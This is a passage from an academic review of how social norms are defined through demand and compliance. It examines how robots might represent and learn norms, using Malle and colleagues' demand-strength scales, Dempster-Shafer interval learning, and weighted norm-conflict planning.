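| Joint definition | Following and mutual demand | Yes | Yes |
| Hart | General conduct and a critical attitude to it | Yes | Yes, and members accept the demands as legitimate |
| Bicchieri | Preferences conditional on expectations | No | No |
| Brennan and colleagues | Normative attitudes and knowledge of them | No | No, other normative attitudes are enough |
| Dietrich and Spiekermann | Communicated wishes that something be obligatory | No | They must at least signal it |

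Some other philosophers accept the compliance condition. Dietrich and Spiekermann list Andrei Marmor and Raimo Tuomela among those who require a conforming practice, and Lawless names Philip Pettit.

### The argument for requiring compliance

Perry (2012), in *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance*, suggests that Hart may have seen no need to defend his requirement of general conduct. He was replacing a theory that explained law by a habit of obedience, and perhaps he simply kept the habit. A defender of the joint definition could, however, put together an argument from points that Hart and Bicchieri make about why people uphold conventional rules:

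1. A group's norm makes a difference to what its members do.
2. It does so because members conform, and demand conformity, partly on the ground that others conform.
3. If most members don't comply, the rest find out.
4. Those who find out stop conforming and stop demanding.
5. Therefore, an instruction that most members don't follow is not a norm, or will not remain one for long.

The first premise is plausible, and it fairly challenges accounts based on attitudes alone. In *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri reports that people's general attitudes correlate only weakly with their behaviour, if at all. But a norm can affect behaviour without producing compliance. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described how the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers in Uganda, took pains to avoid gifts that they would have to repay. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help. A norm of repaying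 gifts explains this conduct well, even if nobody ever received a gift. Critics have disputed Turnbull's fieldwork, so Perry claims only that such a society is possible.

If the Ik never receive gifts, the share of recipients who repay them is zero out of zero, so the compliance condition can't be applied. A defender of the condition could restate the rule as "repay gifts or avoid receiving them", which everyone obeys. Perry replies that the defender must then show that the rule *has* to take this form. If a group could have the simpler rule, "repay any gift you receive", then a norm could exist without compliance.

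The second premise is true only of conventional rules, as Hart came to accept. The villagers who avoid lying for their own reasons would not withdraw their demands just because others had begun to lie. Some groups also make demands of outsiders. Counting only the people in a position to comply, as with the surgeons, accounts for one of Perry's examples, an initiation rule among Polish prisoners that applied only to newcomers. It doesn't account for Perry's example of Catholic rules about procreation, which Catholics regard as binding on everyone. These still seem to be Catholic rules even though non-Catholics generally ignore them.

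The Moldovans are an extreme counterexample to the third premise. Norms about private conduct are a more realistic exception, and Bicchieri conjectures that they may last longer than others because nobody can see how many people break them. She also suggests that such norms may decay very quickly once people learn how widely they are broken, as the fourth premise would predict.

Perry challenges the fourth premise by imagining a deadly plague that spreads by touch. Nearly everyone stops shaking hands with new acquaintances. Those at risk apologise for their rudeness, people who are immune keep shaking hands, and everyone else resumes when the plague has passed. The rule that people shake hands with new acquaintances seems to have existed throughout, although most people broke it on most occasions. One could object that the rule always contained an unspoken exception for danger, but Perry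 replies that it might not have.

A simpler example, from the philosopher Rolf Sartorius, does not show that a rule can exist without being generally followed. Sartorius argued that America could have a rule against adultery even if most married people had broken it at least once. But those people might still be faithful nearly all the time, and Hart did not require perfect obedience.

The plague in Perry's example also ends. Geoffrey Warnock agreed that a group might acknowledge a rule that most of its members neglect, but he thought that after long enough it would be natural to describe the rule as fading away. This is to be expected because, as Dietrich and Spiekermann observe, people who preach something without doing it may fail to convey that they support it. Dietrich and Spiekermann allow exceptions where others can't see the conduct, as in a secret ballot, or where the standard is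 very hard to meet, such as loving one's enemies. In ordinary cases, though, a colleague who leaves dirty mugs in the sink will have little success demanding that others wash theirs.

The argument therefore explains fairly well why conventional norms tend to disappear when people stop following them, but it is a much weaker reason to put compliance into the definition. If low compliance has already destroyed the demand, the instruction fails the demand condition, and the compliance condition excludes nothing more. If the demand has survived, either people haven't noticed the violations or they have kept up the demand despite them. In that case, the third or the fourth premise is false, and the argument gives no reason to deny that the norm exists.

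A modeller can still defend the joint definition on practical grounds. Gaus objects to Brennan and colleagues ruling out rival accounts by counterexample, because the ordinary use of "norm" need not match the concept that best explains behaviour. A model that gets the Moldovan case wrong could still be valuable if it predicted much else. To defend the compliance condition this way, the modeller would have to show that an agent does better when it discards demands that most people ignore than when it keeps them and records how often people comply.

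## Putting numbers on demand and compliance

An agent needs a format for recording demand and compliance. Malle, Scheutz, Sarathy and their co-workers tried several between 2017 and 2020. Each format leaves out something about the community, which the agent then can't take into account.

### From a rule to a scale

The simplest format that Malle and colleagues (2019) consider is the conditional rule C → D(A), where C is a set of preconditions and D can be any deontic operator. For a library, the preconditions might include shelves, desks and people reading. Malle and colleagues doubt that people check these one by one. They think it more plausible that people use all the features together to judge how likely it is that they are in a library.

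The if-then arrow causes two problems. It makes any rule about libraries true of anyone outside a library, and it keeps a rule in force whatever conditions one adds to the "if" part. If being in a library means that you must be quiet, then being in a library that is on fire also means that you must be quiet. A designer could add "unless there is a fire", but there would always be another exception to add.

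With the two-place operator D(A, C), quiet in a library and shouting in a burning library are separate entries, and neither follows from the other. Malle and colleagues don't specify what makes such an entry true. One approach in deontic logic ranks situations from better to worse. Quiet is then obligatory in a library if the best situations in a library are quiet, and the best situations in a burning library may well be noisy. In *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, Pigozzi and van der Torre use such preferences for the related puzzle of what people ought to do after they have broken a rule.

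In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (2017), Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle had already tied the operator to its context by writing the context as a subscript. They also gave the operator an uncertainty interval, a pair of numbers expressing how well the evidence supports the claim that the operator applies.

None of these formats can distinguish a suggestion from a strict requirement. In 2019, Malle and colleagues therefore turned the operator into a number between 0 and 1, called the **demand strength**, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 means permitted (optional), and 1 means prescribed. For compliance, they cite Malle's 2018 proposal to treat prevalence (here, the share of people who comply) as a confidence interval around the demand strength.

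| Format | Demand | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| C → D(A) or D(A, C) | an operator without degrees | no entry |
| Operator with an uncertainty interval (2017) | an operator without degrees, and the evidence for it | no entry |
| Number from 0 to 1 with a confidence interval (2019) | the number | the width of the interval |
| Two separate numbers (2020) | the first number | the second number |

### Words for weak and strong demands

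English has many words between "optional" and "required". Malle and colleagues mention preliminary research in which people largely agreed on how to order them. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), Malle then reported four online studies of the question.

In the first study, participants dragged 23 words into order from strongest to weakest, either as prescriptions or as prohibitions. The correlation between one person's order and the group's averaged 0.60 for prescriptions and 0.76 for prohibitions, which suggests that the words are not just loose synonyms. In the second study, other people rated a selection of the words from 1 to 10, and the average ratings matched the earlier average ranks almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98).

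For the last study, 190 people imagined that somebody was teaching them the norms of a community they were about to join. They ranked eight words and then rated how strongly each expressed the community's wishes, from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"). Malle kept five words on each side whose ranks and ratings were clearly distinct:

| Prescription | Average rating | Prohibition | Average rating |
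|---|---|---|---|
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |

The order of the words seems solid, but the distances between them are less certain. Malle leaves open whether the step from "suggested" to "encouraged" is the same size as the step from "encouraged" to "called for", although both are about one point. It is also unclear how to convert the ratings to the 0-to-1 scale. Different people rated the two columns, and the lowest rating meant "a little bit" rather than "not at all", so the ratings don't show how far either column is from mere permission.

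The ratings measure how insistent a speaker is, while the demand condition concerns how many people make the demand. A community's demand strength has to combine the two, and Malle and colleagues don't explain how. If it is an average, and "suggested" corresponds to 0.7, then a choir in which everybody suggests arriving early would get the same score, 0.7, as a choir in which 40% of the singers strictly require it and the other 60% don't care.

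### A divided audience

Averaging is most misleading when people make opposite demands, as the concert audience does about applause between movements. In the table, anyone who insists on applause counts as 1, anyone who insists on silence as 0, and anyone who doesn't mind as 0.5. The figures are invented.

| Audience | Insist on applause | Don't mind | Insist on silence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
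| Indifferent | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Evenly split | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Mostly indifferent | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Unevenly split | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.6 |

For the evenly split audience, the average means "permitted", although nobody in it thinks applause is optional. A newcomer who relied on this number would feel free to clap or not, and would annoy half the audience either way. The unevenly split audience appears to lean slightly towards applause, although 40% of it is strictly opposed. The later scale from −1 to +1 has the same fault, since the evenly split audience averages 0, which also means "permitted".

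The joint definition doesn't distinguish the first two audiences either. If a norm requires more than half of the members to demand it, neither audience has a norm about applause. That seems right for both, but it omits the fact that would matter most to the newcomer. An agent could avoid the problem by separately storing the share of people who prescribe an act and the share who prohibit it.

Economists who measure norms have run into similar difficulties. In *Experimental methods*, Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) review their techniques and describe a shift from asking people what they believe the average or most common opinion is to asking how they believe opinions are distributed. In the most widely used technique, which Krupka and Weber introduced in 2013, participants rate how socially appropriate an action is and earn money if they pick the most common rating. Krupka and Weber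 offered four ratings and left out a neutral one, because participants might have converged on it for reasons unrelated to the norm. As a result, somebody who thinks the action is neither appropriate nor inappropriate has to choose one side or the other.

Averages can also mislead about conduct. Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues (2025) point out that research on descriptive norms usually characterises a group by its average behaviour. In their experiments, participants responded to the spread and shape of other people's behaviour as well as its average. In the working-paper version, they report that when that behaviour was polarised, most participants preferred an extreme action to an intermediate one, even though the intermediate action was less risky.

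### What the interval can express

A confidence interval normally shows how precisely somebody has estimated a number, and it narrows with more evidence. Suppose a robot asks library visitors how strongly they demand quiet, and their answers average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.98 after 25 answers, and from about 0.89 to 0.91 after 2,500.

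Suppose that half of the visitors make noise. If the width of the interval represents non-compliance, the interval has to stay wide however many visitors the robot watches, but if the width represents a lack of evidence, the interval has to narrow as the robot watches more of them. One width can't represent both, because a robot with a wide interval around 0.9 couldn't tell whether it should keep watching or had already seen that people ignore the rule.

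Malle and colleagues give this proposal only one sentence in 2019, and the 2020 chapter drops it. In that chapter, demand and compliance each have a number, and each number can have its own interval. An agent can then record that it is sure about the demand but unsure about the compliance, or the reverse.

The 2017 intervals represent only evidence, and they clearly distinguish split opinion from a lack of data. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle trained a learning algorithm on people's judgements about what is permitted in a library and in a boardroom. Everyone agreed that reading is permitted in a library, and the algorithm's interval was [0.63, 1.0]. Only 42% accepted talking there, and the interval was [0.27, 0.64]. There were no data on using computers in a boardroom, so the interval stayed at [0, 1].

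The width of the uncertainty interval seems to depend on the amount of data, while disagreement among the participants affects its position. Sarathy and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to imperfect agreement, but their intervals for reading and talking are equally wide (0.37), even though participants agreed completely about one and were divided about the other.

Each of these intervals belongs to a single operator, so this format can also distinguish the two concert audiences. In the evenly split audience, "applause is obligatory" and "applause is forbidden" would both have intervals around 0.5. In the indifferent audience, both would be close to 0. However, the format cannot represent compliance. It also cannot represent a weak demand, because each source of evidence can only count for a norm, count against it or leave it open.

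### Related but not reducible

Malle and colleagues expect demand and compliance to be closely related, because people are more likely to obey a norm when others insist on it, but they regard the two as "not reducible to each other". On this view, an agent needs a separate number for each because it cannot calculate one from the other. Demand can persist while compliance declines, and people may widely comply with a weakly demanded norm if complying benefits them anyway.

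They add that, as a first approximation, demand is a linear function of compliance and other factors, such as how severe the consequences are. With *f* for the share of people who comply, *v* for severity, and constants *a*, *b* and *c*, this amounts to:

> demand strength = *a* × *f* + *b* × *v* + *c*

This estimate may work well enough for established norms, but it would fail for habits such as leaving salt out of coffee. It would also fail when compliance changes and demand does not, which is when an agent needs a separate number for demand. If *a* is 0.5 and compliance with a rule of quiet falls from 90% to 50%, the estimated demand falls by 0.2, even if every visitor insists on quiet as firmly as before.

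Malle and colleagues treat warnings and sanctions, as well as compliance, as evidence of demand. But the more weight the agent gives to compliance, the less able it is to notice when what people do differs from what they demand of each other.

### The scene experiments

The picture studies from the 2020 chapter go back to two experiments that Sarathy and colleagues reported in 2017, with the most detailed results on permissions. In the generation experiment, 100 online participants did the same one-minute listing task, and some of them listed what one is allowed to do in a scene. For the library, 84% of those asked about permissions listed reading, 68% studying, 47% sitting and 32% being quiet.

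The detection experiment had 360 participants, who answered yes or no about 14 actions per picture. Seven actions came from that picture's own list, and seven were imported from other pictures' lists. For the library, the imported actions included eating, running and washing one's hands. Participants who judged permissions accepted actions from the picture's own list 97.2% of the time and imported actions 66.1% of the time. The rate for imported actions was 43% in the library and 75% on a jogging path, where fewer actions are out of place.

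The two 2017 papers give different figures for how specific the lists were to each scene. Sarathy and colleagues' first paper has 56 permitted actions (the top seven for each of eight scenes), of which only five appeared in more than one scene, which would make 91% unique to one scene. *Learning Behavioral Norms* reports 84% for permitted actions and 95% for prescribed actions. Perhaps the first paper counts an action that appears in two scenes once and the second counts it twice, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because five such actions would fill ten of the 56 places and leave 82% unique, not 84%.

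*Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiments more fully and uses the top ten actions for each scene. In this analysis, 82.5% of permissions were unique to one scene, nearly as high a share as for prescriptions. The percentage evidently depends on the length of the lists and the counting method.

In a further study, they asked some people what they would *want* to do in each scene and others what came to mind. The first group's lists overlapped with the prescriptions but were clearly distinguishable from them, and the second group's lists were very different. This is good evidence that the original participants were reporting norms and not just describing pleasant or typical activities.

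Some of the agreement may be due to how the researchers cleaned the data. In the detection experiment, they removed 17 participants who had said yes to five or fewer of the 28 actions from the scenes' own lists, because they thought these people had misunderstood or were not cooperating. This is probably true of most of them, but the rule would also remove anyone who understood the task and disagreed with the lists.

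A more serious limitation for the joint definition is that neither experiment measured compliance. Participants gave their opinions about photographs, and nobody observed how people behaved in the places shown. Malle and colleagues still call these results "prevalence". In the 2019 paper, they support the claim that most people comply with genuine norms by citing "prevalence rates" of 94% to 21%, but these are the shares of participants who mentioned a norm. In the 2020 chapter, they define prevalence as how far a community obeys a norm, but later use the share of people who say the norm applies as an index of it. The Pew survey on phones showed how much opinion and conduct can differ.

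The experiments didn't measure demand strength either. Someone who says that an action is allowed may think it optional or obligatory. Being quiet in a library was on the list of permitted actions, though most people would presumably call it required. A "yes" therefore only places an action somewhere between 0.5 and 1 on the scale. The experimenters also didn't ask participants whether they would object to someone who did something else. The experiments established that people agree about what is allowed, which is useful for giving a robot an initial list of norms but doesn't supply a number for either compliance or demand strength.

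### When norms conflict

When an agent can't obey all of its norms at once, Malle and colleagues want it to choose the action that breaks the fewest and weakest demands. They cite a planning method for robots as an example of how to do this.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give each norm a weight. The robot may suspend a norm at any time step, but pays a cost equal to the norm's weight each time it does so. It then looks for the plan with the lowest expected total cost, with each step into the future counting 1% less than the one before. They tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner with four norms:

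| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them come to harm | 40,000 |

In one scenario, there is broken glass on the floor and the robot can't warn anybody. Leaving the glass for one step carries an expected penalty of 5,001, which is 1 for the dirty floor plus 40,000 × 0.125 for the one-in-eight chance that the person walks in. Vacuuming it up carries a penalty of 200 for the damage to the robot, so the robot vacuums.

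In another scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. There is an 80% chance that the call will still be going on when the robot arrives, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass where it is.

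These choices are sensible, but they depend on how much future violations are discounted as well as on the strength of the norms. If each future step counted 0.5% less than the last instead of 1%, the total penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 200, and the robot would vacuum it up. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less. They also acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms, so the method soon becomes impractical.

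The designers chose the weights by hand. Malle and colleagues would like the weights to come from the community's demands, but the ratings of English words can't be used directly. "Required" has an average rating of 10.30 and "suggested" 5.36. With these ratings as weights, a robot would break one requirement to avoid ignoring two suggestions, which have a combined weight of 10.72. A designer would have to stretch the scale considerably to get close to the 40,000 to 1 ratio between the weights for injuring somebody and leaving a mess.

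In the 2020 chapter, Malle and colleagues extend the method to conflicts between norms and the robot's own task. They treat "be efficient" as another norm, with a strength of perhaps 0.3 on the scale from −1 to +1, and weigh it against politeness as they would any other norm. They penalize the robot for violations but don't reward it for compliance, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards for all the prohibitions it isn't breaking.

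Weighing norms in this way assumes that the agent has recorded them correctly. An agent's older records sometimes contradict its newer ones because people add exceptions or change their minds. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) developed a logical calculus for these cases, in which a later or more specific statement can override the agent's earlier conclusions. Demand strength would help little here, since the agent has to work out what people now demand before it can estimate how strongly they demand it.

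None of these calculations includes compliance. With a weight of 5, the robot's penalty for interrupting a phone call is 5 whether nearly everybody in the building refrains from it or hardly anybody does. In Malle and colleagues' scheme, compliance can affect the robot's choice only indirectly, by helping to determine whether an instruction counts as a norm or by raising the estimate of how strongly people demand it.

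## Learning norms from mixed evidence

A robot that has just arrived in a library has no figures for demand or compliance. It may find a sign by the door, several people reading, two people chatting at the checkout desk, and someone frowning at them. Sarathy and colleagues' 2017 algorithm turns such evidence into norms with uncertainty intervals. It uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of belief that lets an agent leave part of a question undecided.

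### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

In ordinary probability, whatever an agent doesn't assign to "yes" goes to "no". Glenn Shafer, who developed Dempster-Shafer theory in the 1970s from earlier work by Arthur Dempster, thought this unsuitable for much everyday evidence. *Probability judgement* (Shafer, 2016) gives an example in which his friend Betty, who is reliable with a probability of 0.9, tells him that a limb fell on his car. If she is reliable, a limb fell, but one may have fallen even if she isn't. Her word therefore justifies a belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and a belief of 0 that none did, with the remaining 0.1 supporting neither answer.

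The theory starts from a set of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. For the status of an act, the set could be {obligatory, optional, impermissible}. The agent divides its belief, a total **mass** of 1, among the answers. Shafer (2016) explains in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* that the agent can also assign some of this mass to a group of answers without dividing it among the members.

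Olson and Forbus describe a case where this helps. A child on a first visit to a steakhouse sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor, and nobody objects. Throwing shells is apparently allowed, but the visitor can't tell whether it is obligatory or optional. Suppose the child puts a mass of 0.6 on the pair {obligatory, optional} and the other 0.4 on the whole set, which amounts to having no opinion. (The 0.6 is invented.) Two numbers then follow for any answer or group of answers A:

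- **Belief**, Bel(A), is the total mass on A and on any group that lies entirely inside A.
- **Plausibility**, Pl(A), is the total mass on every group that overlaps with A. It equals 1 − Bel(not A).

The uncertainty interval for A is [Bel(A), Pl(A)]. "Permissible", which covers "obligatory" and "optional", gets [0.6, 1]. "Impermissible" gets [0, 0.4], and "optional" gets [0, 1] because the child has no evidence that distinguishes it from "obligatory".

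A waiter then remarks that guests can throw their shells on the floor if they like. The child puts 0.9 on "optional" and 0.1 on the whole set. **Dempster's rule** combines the two sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other, and giving the product to the answers that both allow:

| | Waiter: optional (0.9) | Waiter: no information (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Scene: obligatory or optional (0.6) | optional, 0.54 | obligatory or optional, 0.06 |
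| Scene: no information (0.4) | optional, 0.36 | any of the three, 0.04 |

"Optional" now has a mass of 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.90 and an interval of [0.90, 1], while the interval for "impermissible" has shrunk to [0, 0.04].

When sources contradict each other, some of the products have no answer to go to. Dempster's rule discards these and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. If *K* is the discarded mass, the combined mass on a group *c* is:

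> *m*(*c*) = (sum of *m*₁(*a*) × *m*₂(*b*) over all *a* and *b* whose overlap is *c*) ÷ (1 − *K*)

Suppose Sally, who is as reliable as Betty, tells Shafer that no limb fell. They can't both be reliable, so we discard the 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 probability that they are. That leaves 0.09 for Betty alone being reliable, 0.09 for Sally alone and 0.01 for neither. Dividing each by their total, 0.19, gives 9/19, 9/19 and 1/19, so the interval for "a limb fell" is [0.47, 0.53]. If Sally had agreed with Betty, it would have been [0.99, 1].

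The rule assumes that the sources are independent. Betty and Sally may both report a burglar because they heard the same dog, so Shafer warns against combining their reports directly. Evidence about norms often has this problem. For example, if ten visitors learned a library's rules from the same out-of-date sign, their reports are not independent.

### Norms with intervals

Sarathy and colleagues call a norm "belief-theoretic" when its deontic operator has an uncertainty interval. They illustrate this with an imaginary agent's norms for a library:

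| Claim about the library | Interval |
|---|---|
| Being quiet is obligatory | [0.9, 1] |
| Reading is permitted | [0.8, 0.95] |
| Yelling is forbidden | [0.9, 1] |
| Talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] |
| Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] |

The centre of the interval is the agent's best estimate of whether the operator applies, and the width is supposed to show how much evidence the agent has. Sarathy and colleagues describe the interval for "talking is obligatory" as narrow and the one for "talking is forbidden" as wider, but both are 0.3 wide and differ only in their centres, which are 0.15 and 0.45.

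The two claims about what is forbidden share a context and an operator. Sarathy and colleagues call a group of claims that share both a "norm frame", but Olson and Forbus use that phrase for something else, so **norm set** is a clearer name. The algorithm learns one norm set at a time.

### How the algorithm works

Each piece of evidence comes from a source, such as a visitor, a librarian or a sign. For every norm in the set, the source supplies an "endorsement", which is 1 if the source supports the norm, 0 if it opposes it, and otherwise unknown. The source also has a weight for its reliability. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

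1. List every way in which the norms could be true or false. With *k* norms there are 2ᵏ combinations, so the 14 actions that participants judged for each picture in the scene experiments require 16,384.
2. Put all the mass on the complete list, so that every norm starts at [0, 1].
3. Take the next source, and choose a weight *p*₁ for the old belief and *p*₂ for the new evidence, with *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1.
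4. For each norm N, calculate its belief and plausibility given the source's answers, *d*:
   - Bel(N | *d*) = Bel(N and *d*) ÷ [Bel(N and *d*) + Pl(*d* without N)]
   - Pl(N | *d*) = Pl(N and *d*) ÷ [Pl(N and *d*) + Bel(*d* without N)]
5. Mix old and new: Bel(N) becomes *p*₁ × Bel(N) + *p*₂ × Bel(N | *d*), and likewise for plausibility.
6. Return to step 3 until there are no sources left.

The formulas in step 4 come from *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (Fagin and Halpern, 2013), which proposes them because Dempster's method of conditioning can give answers that are too definite. Suppose a governor pardons one of three prisoners, A, B and C, at random, and the other two will die. A asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer names B. If A was pardoned, the jailer could have named either B or C. Since nobody knows how he would choose, A's chance of survival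 could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Fagin and Halpern's formulas give exactly this range, while Dempster's method gives 1/2, as though the jailer always named B when he could.

Fagin and Halpern define their formulas only when the belief in *d* is above 0. The agent's starting beliefs don't meet this condition, because all the mass is on the complete list and no smaller set of answers has any belief. The values in step 4 therefore have to come from the new source's evidence. Sarathy and colleagues' general equations use that evidence, although their listing of the algorithm omits the labels that show it.

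On this reading, a yes in step 4 makes both conditional values 1, and a no makes both 0. The source's reliability cancels out. If its answers have a mass of only 0.6, a yes still gives 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0) = 1. A designer who wants an unreliable source to count for less has to give it a smaller *p*₂.

An agent that gives a weight of 0.9 to its old belief and 0.1 to each answer would update as follows:

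| Answers so far | Five yeses, then five noes | Five noes, then five yeses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 1 | [0.10, 1] | [0, 0.90] |
| 5 | [0.41, 1] | [0, 0.59] |
| 6 | [0.37, 0.90] | [0.10, 0.63] |
| 10 | [0.24, 0.59] | [0.41, 0.76] |

The same ten answers lead to different intervals when their order changes, because later answers have more weight. The tenth has a weight of 0.1, while the first has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.04. If the agent accepted any norm whose interval was centred above 0.5, it would accept this one only when the yeses came last. Dempster's rule would give the same result in either order.

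Kulasekere, Premaratne and colleagues (2004) proposed this kind of weighted mixture earlier, in *Conditioning and updating evidence*, and described the weight on old evidence as its "inertia". Favouring recent evidence makes sense if a community is changing its norms. If the norm is stable, the order in which visitors happen to arrive affects the result when it shouldn't.

The width of the interval, on the other hand, doesn't depend on the answers at all. Yes or no, each one multiplies the width by 0.9, so after *n* answers it is *w* = 0.9ⁿ. If *m* is the share of yeses, with recent ones weighted more heavily, the interval is:

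> [(1 − *w*) × *m*, (1 − *w*) × *m* + *w*]

When every answer is a yes or a no, the interval therefore encodes only the weighted share of yeses and the number of answers. The agent also updates each norm without using the others, so a program could store 14 pairs of numbers and ignore the 16,384 combinations. The combinations would matter if a designer wanted the agent to learn, for example, that people who object to talking also object to yelling.

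Sarathy and colleagues mostly leave unknown answers out of their explanation of the algorithm. For an unknown, the formulas give conditional values of 0 and 1, which widen the interval towards [0, 1]. Five unknowns after five yeses would change [0.41, 1] to [0.24, 1], even though the agent had received no evidence against the norm. A designer could prevent this by setting *p*₂ to 0 for unknowns.

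### The library and the boardroom

Sarathy and colleagues first tried the algorithm on 30 participants' judgements about a library and a jogging path. They also ran it repeatedly with the answers in random order, and the results were close to those of a single run. Order therefore matters less when yes and no answers are well mixed.

The second test added uncertainty about where the agent is. Sarathy and colleagues simulated two agents that walk from a library into a boardroom, learning six permissions for each place. Agent 1 always knows which room it is in. Agent 2 is unsure near the doorway, so it counts what it learns there towards both rooms. Some of the results were:

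| Permitted action | Participants who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Drinking in the library | no data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |
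| Drinking in the boardroom | 72% | [0.44, 0.81] | [0.44, 0.81] |

For all ten norms with data, Agent 1's interval includes the share of participants who said yes. This is a modest success, because the algorithm received the answers from which Sarathy and colleagues calculated those shares. Its intervals are all about 0.37 wide, and the formula above reproduces them to within about 0.02 when *w* is 0.37 and *m* is the plain share of yeses.

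Agent 2's intervals miss the participants' share for six of the ten norms. It rated talking in the library as probably permitted because it included evidence from the boardroom, where everyone accepts talking. It also estimated the norm for drinking in the library without any data from there. Yet its intervals are only about 0.22 wide for the four actions that participants judged in both rooms, because it counted the doorway evidence twice and so had more answers for each room.

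Sarathy and colleagues predicted this narrowing, but they also expected the agent that was unsure of its context to be less certain about the norms. Instead, its narrower intervals indicated more certainty. A robot that used interval width to decide when to ask for help would therefore ask less often when it was confusing two rooms.

### Learning what a polite request means

*Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms* (Wen, Siddiqui and Williams, 2020) used the same algorithm to help robots understand indirect requests. A customer who says "I could use some noodles" is literally making a statement, but a waiter should bring noodles. Wen and colleagues asked 163 people online what speakers might mean by such sentences. They then had 37 people in a laboratory judge possible meanings in two of four situations each. The listener either was or wasn't a waiter,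 and the setting was either a restaurant or a friend's house.

A robot has to decide which of the learned rules to adopt. Wen and colleagues accepted a rule if the centre of its interval was above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 they accepted 115 rules, and with 0.81 only six. They expect that a robot with a low threshold will have to ask people what they meant more often.

Their results also show the effect of order in real data. When the listener was a waiter, 27% of participants thought "Can you get some noodles?" could be a request for permission, and 27% thought it could be a request to cook noodles. The intervals were [0.194, 0.461] for permission and [0.024, 0.291] for cooking. They are equally wide, as expected from the same number of answers, but their centres differ by 0.17, probably because the people who chose "cook" came earlier in the data.

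The algorithm works here because participants answered one question, about what a sentence means. Their answers don't show how many customers speak politely or how many people demand that they do. Wen and colleagues call the rules politeness norms, but counting them as norms under the joint definition would require further evidence.

### What a single interval leaves out

In the library and boardroom test, the evidence was likewise only people's judgements about what is permitted. But Sarathy and colleagues also intend the algorithm to learn from observation, and they suggest treating a person who is quiet in a library as endorsing the norm that quiet is obligatory. Evidence of compliance would then go into the same interval as evidence of approval or demand.

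An act is sometimes fair evidence of approval. For example, people who read in a library presumably think reading is allowed there. But people also do things they object to, as the Pew survey on phones suggested. A robot that counted each use of a phone around other people as approval would conclude that hardly anyone objects to it.

Suppose a robot is learning whether quiet is obligatory in three libraries. In each, it watches ten visitors and asks ten others whether they demand quiet from people. It counts a quiet visitor or a "yes" as 1, and a noisy visitor or a "no" as 0. So that order makes no difference, the ones and zeros alternate in all three libraries, starting with a one.

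| Library | Visitors who are quiet | Visitors who demand quiet | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet by habit | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | [0.42, 0.54] |
| Noisy but strict | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | [0.42, 0.54] |
| Divided | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | [0.42, 0.54] |

If the robot beeps, everybody in the strict library will complain and nobody in the habit library will, but the robot can't tell from the interval which of the two it is in. It can't apply the joint definition either, because the result depends on the library. With both thresholds at 50%, the divided library barely qualifies as having a norm of quiet, the habit library fails the demand condition, and the strict library fails the compliance condition.

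Giving the two kinds of evidence different weights would not solve this, because a single average can't determine two unknown shares. If answers counted twice as much as observations, the habit and strict libraries would get different intervals. But a library with 100% compliance and 25% demand would look the same as one with no compliance and 75% demand, because the weighted average is 50% in both.

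Sarathy and colleagues' data format records each source, so the information is available until the algorithm merges it. The robot could run the algorithm twice, once on what it saw and once on what people told it. In the habit library, it would then get [0.65, 1] for compliance and [0, 0.35] for demand. The 2020 format can store both results because it has a separate interval for each quantity.

### Which evidence bears on which condition

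To keep two intervals, an agent has to decide where each piece of evidence belongs. Malle and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence in their 2019 paper, and most of them bear more on one condition than the other:

| Evidence | Compliance | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | sometimes, as a report of what people do | directly, including its strength |
| Behaviour | directly for prescriptions, poorly for prohibitions | weakly |
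| Consequences | not on their own | indirectly, through costs and benefits |
| Approval and disapproval | a reproach shows that somebody broke the norm | directly, including its strength |

Explicit instructions are the most direct evidence of a norm. Their wording can show how strong the demand is, though the 2017 intervals can't represent this. Instructions can also include information about compliance, as when a fundraiser says that everybody here is making a donation, although the fundraiser has a motive to exaggerate. Malle and colleagues point out that instructions are rare, since few laws appear on signs and people seldom state norms aloud.

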